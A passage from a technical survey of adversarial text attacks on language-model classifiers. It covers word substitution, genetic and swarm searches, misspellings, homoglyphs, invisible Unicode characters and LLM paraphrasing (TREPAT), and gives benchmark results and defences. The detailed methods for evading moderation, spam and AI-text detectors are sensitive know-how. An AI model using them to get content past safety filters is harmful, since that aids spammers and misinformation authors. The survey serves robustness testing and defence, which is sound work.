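Przybyła and colleagues switched this feature off because it was too slow on long documents. The original attack used 48 suggestions, but TextAttack uses only 8 by default, which reduces the figure to 512. Two tests of "BERT-ATTACK" may therefore have used rather different programs.

BAE has four modes: replace a word, insert a word next to it, do one or the other, or do both. TextAttack's recipe only replaces words, while Przybyła and colleagues describe the version in BODEGA as replacing and inserting words.

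CLARE uses suggestions from RoBERTa to replace a word, insert one or merge two neighbouring words into one. For example, it could turn "the shocking report" into "the damning report", "the shocking new report" or "the exposé".

Results from TextAttack versions before 0.2.15 need some caution, because that release fixed two bugs. One made the component that takes words from a masked language model pick the least probable suggestions first, and the other made average query counts too low. Anyone who reports a test should therefore give the toolkit's version and any settings that differ from the original attack.

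### Searching more widely

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered texts. It favours those that come closest to changing the label, combines the replacements from pairs of them, and adds random changes. This lets it find combinations of words that a greedy search would miss, but it needs many more queries. TextAttack stores the victim model's outputs and reuses them for repeated texts, which made the Genetic attack run five times as fast. Its documentation still recommends a quicker variant, `faster-alzantot`, because the original recipe checks its wording with a very slow language model.

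Particle swarm optimisation also works with a group of altered texts, called particles. Each particle has a velocity, which sets how likely its words are to change, and the group moves towards the best versions found so far. SememePSO combines this search with replacements from HowNet, a dictionary that breaks meanings into basic units called sememes.

The results of such searches depend heavily on how many queries they are allowed. In August 2026, TextAttack's developers used a news-topic classifier to compare an ordinary particle swarm with LEAP, a variant that makes occasional long jumps.

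| | LEAP | Ordinary swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with no limit (20 texts) | 95% | 95% |
| Average queries with no limit | 44,072 | 46,753 |
| Success rate with a limit of 2,000 queries (100 texts) | 24% | 23% |

The choice between the two made little difference, but the limit cut the success rate by about three quarters. Making 44,072 queries at 50 posts a day would take about 2.4 years. So although the 95% success rate shows that adversarial examples exist for nearly all these texts, an outsider might not be able to find them.

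The extended version of BeamAttack by Fazla and colleagues takes the best $k$ partly altered texts at each step, tries $b$ suggestions from RoBERTa in each, and keeps the best $k$ of the $k \times b$ results. With $k = 2$ and $b = 6$, it compares 12 texts per step. It stops after finding a set number of successful examples and returns the one BLEURT rates closest in meaning to the original.

BeamAttack can also delete a word or leave it unchanged. In the invented example, the first step would produce versions with "shocking" deleted (0.58), replaced by "startling" (0.66), replaced by "appalling" (0.85) or left alone (0.91). With $k = 4$, BeamAttack would keep all four and could then test whether "crooked" is enough on its own.

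Fazla and colleagues compared BeamAttack with BERT-ATTACK and with OpenFact, the best entry in the InCrediblAE competition. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes how its team combined several existing attacks from the two toolkits. These are the BODEGA scores against BERT:

| Task | BERT-ATTACK | BeamAttack | OpenFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Propaganda | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
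| Fact-checking | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Rumours | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| COVID-19 tweets | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

BeamAttack did far better than BERT-ATTACK on every task, and a combination of older attacks did about as well as BeamAttack or better. The scores overstate how well BeamAttack works, because human judges found that few of its examples kept the original meaning. It also needs many queries, roughly twice as many as the Genetic attack when attacking BERT on rumour threads.

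Fazla and colleagues also tried ranking words with LIME, a method that explains individual decisions. LIME changes different sets of words, records the victim model's outputs and fits a simple model to them. Its estimate for each word therefore draws on many combinations instead of a single deletion. LIME gave better results on partisan news and fact-checking against BERT and RoBERTa, but it needed far more queries, even after the researchers cut the number of altered versions of the text from 5,000 to 500.

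HotFlip requires white-box access. Instead of submitting every possible replacement, it uses the gradient to estimate their effects. If $e_w$ and $e_{w'}$ are the vectors of the old and new words, and $L$ is the victim's error, then

$$L(x') - L(x) \approx (e_{w'} - e_w) \cdot \nabla_{e_w} L(x)$$

One gradient calculation gives an estimate for every word in the vocabulary. The estimates are rough because the formula is accurate only for tiny changes, and replacing a word is a large change.

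Full access to the model does not guarantee a strong attack. Morris and colleagues ran several recipes against a sentiment classifier that was 77.3% accurate. HotFlip, which requires full access, reduced its accuracy to 64.6%, while TextFooler, which used only the model's output scores, reduced it to 2.2%. HotFlip's recipe limits how many words it can change and TextFooler's does not, which probably explains much of the difference.

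### An evolutionary attack from 2026

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, June 2026) introduced GAversary, a genetic algorithm that makes more use of context. It stores each altered text as a list of replacements and their positions. Every text in the first generation has up to five replacements. The attack then favours texts for which the victim's scores for the right and wrong labels are close. To produce a new text, it takes each of the two parents' replacements with 50% probability.

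GAversary then picks a random word to change. Older genetic attacks look for replacements with vectors similar to the original word's. GAversary instead hides the word and looks for replacements whose vectors fit the context, using up to four words on each side. It chooses the one that moves the victim model's prediction furthest towards the wrong label.

Singh and colleagues compared GAversary with BAE and A2T, an attack designed for adversarial training. The table gives their results against BERT.

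| | BAE | A2T | GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Film reviews** (accuracy before attack: 84.2%) | | | |
| Accuracy under attack | 36.5% | 59.8% | 19.5% |
| Words changed | 13.7% | 12.0% | 20.7% |
| Queries per text | 63 | 18 | 133 |
| **News topics** (accuracy before attack: 95.1%) | | | |
| Accuracy under attack | 81.6% | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Words changed | 7.3% | 7.7% | 12.3% |
| Queries per text | 123 | 27 | 218 |

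From these figures, GAversary's success rate was about 77% on film reviews but only 23% on news topics. On reviews, it did best against a smaller network, a WordCNN, cutting its accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE cut it to 27.6%. GAversary's extra queries added little time. Its run against BERT on film reviews took 1,547 seconds, compared with 1,484 for BAE.

The comparison does not show that GAversary searches better. GAversary has no constraint on part of speech or sentence similarity, while BAE has a similarity constraint and A2T has both kinds, so GAversary had more replacements to choose from. Singh and colleagues also left out the strongest older attacks. In 2019, TextFooler cut the accuracy of a BERT film-review classifier to 11.5%, compared with 19.5% for GAversary, although the two teams used different copies of BERT. The paper also gives the population size as 60 in one place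 and 20 in another, which matters for anyone repeating the test.

Singh and colleagues recommend GAversary for offline tests in fields such as finance, law and medicine, where finding as many weaknesses as possible matters more than realistic wording. That seems fair, but a platform that wants to know what a hostile author would post needs stricter constraints.

### Choosing an attack

BODEGA offers the widest comparison for misinformation classifiers. Each cell below gives the share of decisions that an untargeted attack changed, followed by the average number of queries per text. Both are averaged over four victim classifiers.

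| Attack | Hyperpartisan news | Propaganda | Fact-checking | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 90% / 910 | 72% / 76 | 83% / 153 | 62% / 860 |
| Genetic | 81% / 1,741 | 84% / 887 | 77% / 846 | 53% / 2,605 |
| PWWS | 79% / 2,052 | 74% / 132 | 69% / 226 | 46% / 1,107 |
| TextFooler | 77% / 793 | 72% / 62 | 70% / 110 | 46% / 654 |
| BAE | 60% / 589 | 21% / 33 | 53% / 79 | 24% / 311 |
| SememePSO | 40% / 309 | 68% / 100 | 65% / 145 | 26% / 330 |

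BERT-ATTACK is the best starting point. On three of the four tasks, it changed the most decisions and had the highest BODEGA score. On partisan news, one of the three, it used about half as many queries as the Genetic attack. Przybyła and colleagues suggest that it does better because BERT takes context into account, while the Genetic attack and PWWS do not.

The Genetic attack is worth using only on short texts with no query limit. On propaganda it changed 84% of decisions, against 72% for BERT-ATTACK, but used nearly 12 times as many queries. TextFooler is a better choice when queries are limited. On propaganda it changed as many decisions as BERT-ATTACK with 62 queries instead of 76, although its examples were slightly less similar to the originals. DeepWordBug's misspellings are an alternative when edits must be barely visible, but they change far fewer decisions.

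Every attack performed poorly on rumour threads. A thread contains many posts, each with its own clues to credibility, so an attack may have to alter several posts. Tweets are also unlike the well-formed text from which BERT learnt to suggest words.

This ranking does not hold for every classifier. Zeng and colleagues ran their toolkit's attacks against BERT on SST-2, whose film-review sentences are about as long as the propaganda sentences. The Genetic attack, which did best on propaganda, succeeded on 36% of the SST-2 sentences, the lowest rate among the six attacks in the table. BAE, which did worst on propaganda, succeeded on 77%. TextFooler had the highest rate at 90%, followed by BERT-ATTACK at 87% and PWWS at 78%. These three also did well on propaganda.

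The attacks also differ widely in running time. In the SST-2 test, BERT-ATTACK took 2.4 seconds per sentence, TextFooler 5.8, Genetic 54 and SememePSO 102. At those rates, 400 sentences take about 16 minutes with BERT-ATTACK and more than 11 hours with SememePSO.

An attack's failure on a text does not prove that no adversarial example exists, so a single attack can only give a minimum number of vulnerable texts. It therefore makes sense to run several attacks and count a text as vulnerable if any of them succeeds. For example, if BERT-ATTACK succeeds on 83 of 100 texts and TextFooler on 70, at least 83 texts are vulnerable, and the combined count could reach 100 if the attacks fail on different texts.

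### How a poor choice shows in the output

A low success rate can mean that the classifier is robust or that the attack was unsuitable, and query counts help distinguish the two. If most failures come at the query limit, the search needed more queries than the limit allowed, as in the LEAP benchmark. If the attack stops early, it has probably run out of acceptable replacements. BAE used only 33 queries per propaganda sentence in BODEGA. Ranking the words of a 24-word sentence takes 24 queries, which leaves about nine for trying replacements. BAE's 21% success rate therefore probably reflects a shortage of candidates more than the robustness of the classifiers. More suggestions per word, or a different source of words, would make the test fairer.

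A high success rate can be just as misleading, so a tester should read a sample of the altered texts before trusting it. The examples that Singh and colleagues print contain several typical faults:

| Original | Replacement | Attack | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| a powerful piece of filmmaking | short | BAE | Fits the sentence but changes the meaning |
| figures from a real-life story | numerals | GAversary | Wrong sense of the word |
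| over the screen | per | GAversary | Ungrammatical |
| legislation passed on Wednesday | Thursday | A2T | Changes a fact |

Masked language models often produce words that fit the sentence but change its meaning. A stricter similarity constraint or a source that lists synonyms can help. A replacement with the wrong sense suggests that the attack's method of choosing words doesn't take enough account of context. A part-of-speech or grammar check can catch bad grammar. The change from "the" to "per" also suggests a programming error, because GAversary is supposed to leave common words alone.

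Changing facts is the most serious fault an attack can have in a test of misinformation classifiers, because it can change the correct label. Attacks often change facts because names, days and places appear in similar sentences and so have similar vectors. All three attacks replaced proper nouns; Melbourne, for instance, became other Australian cities. Singh and colleagues suggest using a program that recognises names so that attacks can avoid replacing them. For fact-checking, attacks should also leave dates and numbers unchanged.

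## Changing characters: typos, look-alike letters and hidden symbols

Replacing a word can change a fact or the meaning of a sentence. Changing a character inside a word mostly avoids this problem, since the reader still recognises the original word. The classifier often fails to match the altered word to the original because of how its tokeniser splits text.

### How one character hides a word

Early neural classifiers used a dictionary of whole words and replaced anything outside it with a single "unknown" token. Newer tokenisers split an unfamiliar word into fragments instead. The table shows roughly what each approach might produce after a small edit to the word "computer", although the exact fragments differ between tokenisers.

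| Edit | On screen | Whole-word dictionary | Fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | computer | computer | computer |
| Swap two letters | comptuer | unknown | com, pt, uer |
| Add a space | comp uter | unknown, unknown | comp, ut, er |
| Use a Cyrillic "о" | cоmputer | unknown | c, о, mp, uter |
| Add an invisible character | computer | unknown | comp, unknown, uter |

In training, the model learnt what "computer" suggests about a text's class. It learnt much less about "uer", which occurs in few words, or about the unknown token, which stands for thousands of different words. If the altered word was the main evidence for a label, the label can change, even though a reader can still recognise the word.

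A misspelling rarely produces another real word. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) points out that there are $26^7 \approx 8 \times 10^9$ possible seven-letter strings, while a classifier's dictionary often has no more than 50,000 words. The paper also cites psychological research in which swapped letters slowed readers by only about 11%.

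### DeepWordBug and the spelling corrector

The same paper introduced DeepWordBug. The attack first ranks the words, and its authors tried four ways of doing so. One replaces each word with the unknown token and records how far the victim's score falls. Another, the tail score, compares the end of the text with and without the word:

$$T(x_i) = F(x_i, x_{i+1}, \dots, x_n) - F(x_{i+1}, \dots, x_n)$$

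Here $F$ is the victim's score for its original label and $x_i$ is the word in position $i$. In "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", the tail score of "favorite" is the score for "favorite restaurant" minus the score for "restaurant".

DeepWordBug then misspells the words in order of importance. It swaps two neighbouring letters, or replaces, deletes or inserts one, until it reaches a set number of character changes. It needs few queries because it uses them to rank the words and does not test each edit.

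The attack cut a BiLSTM's accuracy on AG News from 90.5% to 21.3% when it used the tail score and was limited to 30 changes. Across eight datasets, the BiLSTM lost 68% of its accuracy on average. A network that reads single characters, and so has no dictionary of words, still lost almost half of its accuracy when the attack used the best ranking method.

These figures come from heavily altered texts. The news items averaged 41 words, so 30 changes could misspell nearly three-quarters of the words in a typical item. One altered email contained "woulg yuo hvae" for "would you have", and most of its other words were similarly misspelled.

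The unknown token can also move a classifier's prediction away from the one an attacker wants. In the spam dataset, about 70% of unknown tokens occurred in spam. Gao and colleagues therefore found it easier to make legitimate email look like spam than to make spam look legitimate, which is what a spammer needs.

An obvious defence is to correct spelling before classifying the text. Gao and colleagues tried this with a free Python autocorrector and an LSTM that was 88.5% accurate on unaltered news items.

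| Edit to each chosen word | Accuracy under attack | With autocorrection |
|---|---|---|
| Insert one letter | 12.3% | 82.1% |
| Swap two letters | 14.8% | 77.3% |
| Replace one letter | 12.3% | 74.9% |
| Delete one letter | 14.1% | 62.4% |
| Replace two letters | 11.9% | 54.5% |
| Delete two letters | 14.3% | 33.7% |

The autocorrector repaired most single errors but did poorly when two letters were missing, probably because several dictionary words then fit equally well. It also slowed the system considerably because it could not process texts in batches.

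### TextBugger and split words

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) presented an attack that edits words in five ways. It can split a word with a space, delete a letter, swap two letters, replace a letter with a similar-looking character or one from a neighbouring key, or replace the whole word. For "foolish", these edits give "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" and "silly".

To save queries on long texts, TextBugger first submits each sentence separately and drops those whose label differs from the whole text's. In the remaining sentences, it ranks words by deleting each one in turn, as TextFooler does. It then tries all five edits on each important word and keeps the one that lowers the score most. The search ends when the label changes or the sentence similarity falls below 0.8.

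Li and colleagues ran the attack on commercial services, then passed the altered texts through a context-aware spelling checker. The table lists the success rates.

| Service | Texts | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon AWS | Film reviews | 100% | 20.8% |
| Microsoft Azure | Film reviews | 100% | 32.2% |
| Google Cloud | Film reviews | 70.1% | 22.2% |
| Google Perspective | Toxic and other comments | 60.1% | 35.6% |
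| ParallelDots | Toxic and other comments | 82.1% | 40.3% |

The attack on Amazon's service changed only 1.2% of the words in a review. Success depended on choosing the right words. In separate tests on models the researchers trained themselves, random edits to 10% of the words succeeded on less than 3% of texts.

Spelling correction removed 41% to 79% of the successful attacks. It undid fewer than 10% of the whole-word replacements, which contain no spelling mistakes. TextBugger's advantage over DeepWordBug after correction therefore comes partly from edits that are not typos.

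Paid annotators gave 94.9% of the altered texts their original labels, compared with 95.5% of the unaltered texts, and noticed only about 30% of the added errors. Split words were the easiest to spot. The companies said in 2018 that they would fix the problem, so the success rates do not apply to their services today.

### Similar texts, but fewer changed decisions

BODEGA gives a better idea of how light misspelling affects more recent classifiers. The table compares average results for DeepWordBug and BERT-ATTACK across the four classifiers attacked.

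| Task | Decisions changed: DeepWordBug / BERT-ATTACK | Similarity of meaning | BODEGA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 33% / 90% | 0.78 / 0.63 | 0.25 / 0.56 |
| Propaganda | 26% / 72% | 0.79 / 0.69 | 0.20 / 0.46 |
| Fact-checking | 31% / 83% | 0.83 / 0.72 | 0.26 / 0.57 |
| Rumours | 19% / 62% | 0.70 / 0.42 | 0.13 / 0.25 |

DeepWordBug kept the texts much closer to the originals but changed less than half as many decisions. Przybyła and colleagues conclude that changing a classifier's decision sometimes requires replacing a whole word.

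The similarity ratings probably undervalue DeepWordBug, because BLEURT also relies on a tokeniser and may lower its rating for a typo that a reader would ignore. Correcting for this would not change the ranking. Even with perfect similarity, DeepWordBug would score at most 0.33 on partisan news, well below BERT-ATTACK's 0.56, and it would also score below BERT-ATTACK on the other three tasks.

The gap between these results and the 2018 ones has at least two likely causes. DeepWordBug's average character similarity on propaganda was 0.96, or about five changed characters in a 130-character sentence, far fewer than the 30 that Gao and colleagues allowed. All the BODEGA victim models also use tokenisers that keep fragments of a misspelt word, whereas a whole-word dictionary discards it.

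### Look-alike letters and invisible characters

Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, includes many characters that look the same, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а". These are called homoglyphs, and swapping one for another barely changes how a text looks. Human judges in the InCrediblAE competition passed 99% of homoglyph edits.

Unicode also has characters that display nothing. *Fall of Giants*, a 2021 paper, lists 24 zero-width characters that can disrupt a classifier's input. In 2018, a security company found that criminals had gotten phishing emails past Microsoft Office 365's filters by putting zero-width characters inside the malicious links.

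Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, tested four kinds of edit that are hard or impossible to see.

| Edit | What the attacker does | What reaches the classifier | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible character | Inserts a zero-width character | A broken word or an unknown token | Delete the character |
| Homoglyph | Replaces a letter with a look-alike | A rare fragment or an unknown token | Map look-alikes to ordinary letters |
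| Reordering | Stores letters in the wrong order, with hidden codes that correct the display | Letters in the wrong order | Put them in the displayed order |
| Deletion | Adds a letter followed by a backspace code | A letter that the screen hides | Apply the backspace |

Their attack searches by differential evolution, which needs only the victim's output. It starts with 32 random sets of edits, each written as a list of numbers for the positions and characters involved. To improve a set, it picks three others, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and replaces some of the numbers with

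$$a + F \times (b - c)$$

where $F$ is a fixed weight between 0 and 2. It keeps the new set if it works at least as well as the old one. With 10 rounds, this takes about 350 queries per text, or seven times the 50-query budget for a social media user.

On 250 toxic sentences, five or fewer edits cut the performance of an IBM classifier by up to 75%. A RoBERTa model that decides whether one sentence follows from another gave the answer the attacker wanted in up to 80% of attempts, and in 79.6% when the attacker could see only the model's label and not its scores. But one of the three possible targets was always the correct answer, so about 33% of attempts would have succeeded with no attack. Without those attempts, the 80% success rate falls to about 70%.

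Invisible characters had no effect on the IBM classifier or on two models from the BERT family. Boucher and colleagues suggest that the training data for these models included such characters or, more probably, that the tokenisers ignored them. BERT's standard tokeniser does delete them before splitting the text.

The same step helps explain why the deletion attack still worked. Removing a backspace code without removing the letter before it leaves a stray letter in the word, and removing the codes that control text direction leaves the letters in the wrong order. A cleaning program therefore has to carry out these codes before it removes them. Deletion attacks are harder to use in practice because copying and pasting usually drops the hidden letters, so the attacker has to submit the raw codes directly.

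Hidden edits can target evidence as well as claims. In *Fact-Saboteurs*, a 2022 study of automatic fact-checking, the search often altered names and main verbs, the words needed to match evidence to a claim.

### What cleaning the text removes

The simplest cleaning step is Unicode normalisation, which converts variants of a letter, such as full-width or mathematical bold forms, to the ordinary one. It does not change a Cyrillic "а" to a Latin "a", because they are different letters in Unicode. Replacing look-alikes requires a separate table. Boucher and colleagues drew their homoglyphs from one published by the Unicode Consortium, so the same table could undo most of their swaps. They warn that a complete table would be very hard to build, because Unicode is so large and a character's appearance depends on the font.

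Another approach is to turn the text into an image and read it back with optical character recognition, which converts scanned pages into text. When Boucher and colleagues tried this with a translation model, it stopped all the invisible-character, reordering and deletion attacks and most homoglyph attacks. However, recognition errors lowered the model's translation score on ordinary text by 6.2%.

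Tests from 2026 show that cleaning is still necessary with newer models. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports a test on a RoBERTa classifier that detects AI-written text. Replacing 5% of the characters with homoglyphs let 13% of the texts escape detection, and replacing 20% let 41% escape. Replacing 30% had no further effect. The paper attributes the effect to rare or unknown tokens. Rare tokens are the more likely cause, because RoBERTa's tokeniser can break any character into bytes and so doesn't need an unknown token.

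Large language models can often repair the text themselves. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) found that popular models recognised many look-alike characters and restored the originals. They missed others, including a version of the digit "7" that people could read easily. An attacker can ask a model about each look-alike and use the ones it fails to recognise.

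Cleaning text does little against edits that are meant to be seen. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) describes an attack that uses conspicuous typography to place a harmful expression inside harmless text. People recognised the expression more than 86% of the time, but thirteen widely used moderation systems, including commercial ones, detected it less than 1% of the time. The attack needed only three queries. Such a text may contain no hidden code or wrong letter to remove, because its visual arrangement conveys the message. Optical character recognition might not help either if it returns all the words without showing which ones stood out.

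### The cost in other languages

A cleaning step that is harmless in English can damage text in other languages. Every letter in the Russian word "сор", meaning litter, has a Latin look-alike, so replacing look-alikes with Latin letters turns it into "cop". Converting only words that mix alphabets repairs "cоmputer" with one Cyrillic letter and leaves Russian words unchanged, but an attacker can evade this by writing "cop" entirely in Cyrillic letters. Deleting every zero-width character also damages text, because Persian spelling uses one of them and many emoji use another.

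The problem is clearest in Arabic. Writers usually leave out diacritics, the small marks that indicate vowels. In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) tested five sentiment classifiers on tweets with diacritics added. In a second attack, they replaced letters with others that differ only by a dot.

| Classifier | Accuracy before attack | With added diacritics | With similar letters |
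|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94% | 2% | 0% |
| CaMeLBERT | 95% | 15% | 17% |
| mBERT | 87% | 45% | 48% |
| XLM-T | 94% | 65% | 73% |
| MARBERT | 99% | 94% | 86% |

The original tweets had no diacritics, so a program that strips them would have completely undone the first attack. But the same letters with different diacritics can form different words, and stripping the marks would remove that distinction wherever a writer had included it. Stripping would not stop the second attack, because both letters in each pair are ordinary Arabic letters and the intended one cannot be looked up in a table. Some of these swaps may also produce a different word, so some of the altered tweets may not be adversarial examples.

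MARBERT did much better than the others. Alajmi and colleagues suggest this is because its training data included informal tweets in many dialects and mixed scripts. Dialects also complicate spelling correction, since a corrector built for standard Arabic may treat a normal regional spelling as a mistake. In any language, a corrector may wrongly change names and slang, and it can miss the disguised spellings that real users invent to get past filters.

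A platform can limit the damage by cleaning only the copy that goes to the classifier and publishing the original. Readers then see the post as it was written, but the classifier may still misjudge text that the cleaning has altered, so its accuracy on ordinary posts in each language is worth measuring before and after adding a cleaning step.

### Testing the whole system

A robustness test should include every cleaning step the live service uses. If the tester attacks the bare model, the results will include attacks that use hidden characters the service would have removed. The test may also miss faults that the cleaning creates, such as stray letters left by a half-removed backspace.

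A defence that cleans up text should be tested by running the attack against the protected model. Gao et al., Li et al. and Boucher et al. all tested their defences on examples made for an unprotected model, so the attacks were not adapted to the defences. An attacker who sees that the service corrects single missing letters can delete two instead, or replace the whole word. Attack success rates measured on cleaned-up examples are therefore likely to be too low.

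The tester should put the cleaning steps inside the function that passes texts to the classifier, so that every query is cleaned and the attack searches for edits that cleaning does not remove. TextAttack's `bad_characters_2021` recipe covers the four hidden edits. Most of these are invisible on the screen, so it also helps to check the output for them with the online detector from Boucher and colleagues.

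## Rewriting phrases and sentences with language models

A spelling corrector or a table of look-alike letters cannot undo a rewrite made of ordinary, correctly spelt words. A rewrite can also change a sentence's structure, such as from passive to active, which single-word replacement cannot do. However, a program that is allowed to change everything in a sentence can easily change its meaning.

### Early paraphrasers

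A syntactically controlled paraphrase network (SCPN) rewrites a sentence to fit a given grammatical template, such as a question or a sentence that opens with a prepositional phrase. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) trained SCPN on more than 50 million pairs of English sentences, with one sentence in each pair machine-translated from Czech. For example, SCPN turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure", and a sentiment classifier that had classified the original correctly misclassified the new version.

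SCPN picks templates without using the victim model's predictions, and a template that doesn't suit the sentence can produce a bad paraphrase. Given a template for a question, it turned "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into "can i get a good burglar when the time comes?"

Iyyer and colleagues used SCPN to paraphrase film-review sentences, with ten random templates per sentence. For 41.8% of the sentences, at least one paraphrase fooled a BiLSTM that had classified the original correctly. Translating the sentences into Czech and back fooled it on 20.2%. Crowd workers labelled 100 of SCPN's successful paraphrases, and their labels matched the original 77.1% of the time, so nearly a quarter of the apparent successes were probably not adversarial examples.

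According to *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024), neither the SCPN paper nor its code explains how to choose a template. The 2024 study's testers therefore submitted one paraphrase for each of the ten templates and kept the paraphrase that worked best.

In *Rewriting Meaningful Sentences via Conditional BERT Sampling* (2020), Xu, Ramirez and Veeramachaneni of MIT presented RewritingSampler, an attack that tries to preserve a sentence's meaning while rewriting it. It changed "Turkey is put on track for EU membership" to "EU puts Turkey on track for full membership", and a BERT classifier's label changed from world news to business. An attack that compares words one by one could not have found this version, because "EU" is not a synonym for "Turkey".

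RewritingSampler repeatedly picks a random position in the sentence, hides the word there and draws a new one. The chance of drawing the word $z$ is proportional to

$$p_{\text{BERT}}(z) \times e^{-\kappa \max(0,\; \sigma - s(z))}$$

Here $p_{\text{BERT}}(z)$ is the probability that BERT gives the word in that position, $s(z)$ is the similarity between the new sentence and the original, and $\sigma$ is the target similarity. The constant $\kappa$ was 1,000 in the tests, so a word that leaves the sentence 0.01 below the target has its chance multiplied by $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005. To calculate the similarity, the program adds up the vectors of the words in each sentence and compares the totals. The totals don't depend on word order, so the attack can rearrange a sentence freely, and "EU puts Turkey on track" and "Turkey puts EU on track" count as identical.

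On news topics, RewritingSampler cut the classifier's accuracy to 49.3%, while TextFooler cut it to 66.7%. Both attacks had to meet the same limits on similarity to the original text and on how unlikely the new text was under GPT-2, an early generative model. With stricter limits, the figures were 76.8% and 84.0%. On short film reviews, the stricter limits removed the difference. The comparison gives RewritingSampler an advantage, because the similarity limit uses the same kind of measure that RewritingSampler uses to choose words.

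Xu and colleagues print examples that show how much such a filter can miss. In one, a $1.7 million fine for Czech phone companies became $3.2 billion. This can still be an adversarial example for a topic classifier, because a wrong figure doesn't change a news story's topic, but it would be useless in a test of fact-checking. In another, the toothpaste maker Colgate-Palmolive became a software maker, and the classifier changed the story's label from business to technology, which is at least partly right.

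### How TREPAT works

Large language models paraphrase far more fluently than SCPN. In TREPAT, Przybyła and colleagues use a large language model to suggest rewordings and a separate search to decide which to apply.

TREPAT first splits the text into fragments, because small language models tend to leave out parts of long sentences. It separates a claim from its evidence, then splits at line breaks and between sentences. It also splits long sentences at commas, colons, dashes and quotation marks if each piece has at least 60 characters. In early trials, shorter pieces gave the model too little context and lost their meaning.

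A language model then rephrases each fragment several times. Przybyła and colleagues tried six instructions: rephrase, paraphrase, simplify, make the style more formal, make it less formal, or simply make changes. They also tried six freely available models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. No model was best on every task, and the smallest, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, did best on rumours and partisan news, so an attacker does not need a powerful model. For the main tests, the researchers chose OLMo, with 7 billion parameters, because its developers are more open about how they built it.

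A whole rephrasing usually changes more than it needs to, so TREPAT cuts it into separate changes. One of the paper's examples starts with this sentence:

> The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent.

A model rephrased it as:

> The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease.

To find the differences, TREPAT uses the Wagner–Fischer algorithm, which calculates the smallest number of additions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into another. If $D(i,j)$ is that number for the first $i$ words of the original and the first $j$ words of the rephrasing, then

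$$D(i,j) = \min \begin{cases} D(i-1,j) + 1 & \text{(delete a word)} \\ D(i,j-1) + 1 & \text{(add a word)} \\ D(i-1,j-1) + c & \text{(keep or replace a word)} \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is 0 if the two words match and 1 if they do not. The program fills in a table of these values and traces the cheapest route back through it. For the food-prices sentence, the total is six edits. Joining neighbouring edits gives three changes:

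- "rise of" becomes "surge in"
- "is resulting in" becomes "has caused"
- "discontent" becomes "unease"

TREPAT discards changes that only add or only delete words. These changes often occur when the model moves a phrase, and applying only half of the move would damage the sentence. It also discards any change that affects more than two-thirds of a fragment or a third of the whole text.

The last step is a beam search, which keeps the five most promising versions at each stage. To illustrate with invented scores, suppose a classifier gives the original sentence a 0.80 probability of being propaganda. Substituting "surge in" lowers the probability to 0.74, "unease" lowers it to 0.69, and "has caused" lowers it to 0.63. TREPAT keeps all three versions and starts combining their changes. If "has caused" and "unease" together lower the probability to 0.48, the label changes and the search ends,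 leaving "rise of" unchanged.

Three changes allow only seven altered versions, but 20 changes in a longer text allow more than a million, so the search has to be selective. If TREPAT runs out of changes to try, it prompts the language model to rephrase the best version so far.

### Results with 50 queries

Przybyła and colleagues limited each attack to 50 queries per text. They tested a full version of TREPAT, which applies changes step by step, and a simple version, which submits whole rephrasings. They also adapted BERT-ATTACK to the limit by having it choose words at random instead of using queries to rank them. The table shows the share of BERT's decisions that each attack changed, followed by the BODEGA score.

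| Attack | Hyperpartisan news | Propaganda | Fact-checking | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 0% / 0.00 | 34.6% / 0.23 | 30.9% / 0.23 | 5.3% / 0.03 |
| BERT-ATTACK, random words | 11.0% / 0.07 | 34.6% / 0.23 | 16.8% / 0.12 | 6.3% / 0.03 |
| BeamAttack | 0% / 0.00 | 24.0% / 0.17 | 10.1% / 0.09 | 3.6% / 0.03 |
| TREPAT, whole rephrasings | 30.0% / 0.26 | 56.3% / 0.16 | 64.4% / 0.38 | 17.1% / 0.10 |
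| TREPAT, step by step | 18.5% / 0.17 | 38.7% / 0.23 | 44.4% / 0.33 | 14.2% / 0.12 |

TREPAT's advantage is greatest on long texts, where word-by-word attacks run out of queries. On the short propaganda sentences, BERT-ATTACK did as well as the step-by-step version.

Whole rephrasings changed more decisions than step-by-step changes on every task, but on propaganda they kept less of the original meaning, with an average similarity of 0.54 compared with 0.71. On news articles their average similarity was 0.90, probably because rephrasing a few fragments leaves most of a 709-word article untouched. A high score for the whole article is weak evidence that the rephrased fragments kept their meaning.

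The results were similar for the other classifiers. One of the two versions of TREPAT had the highest BODEGA score, or tied for it, in 15 of the 16 combinations of classifier and task. The exception was propaganda with Gemma 7B, where BERT-ATTACK scored slightly higher. TREPAT also led with limits of 10 and 100 queries. At 250 queries, BeamAttack's more exhaustive search began to give it an advantage.

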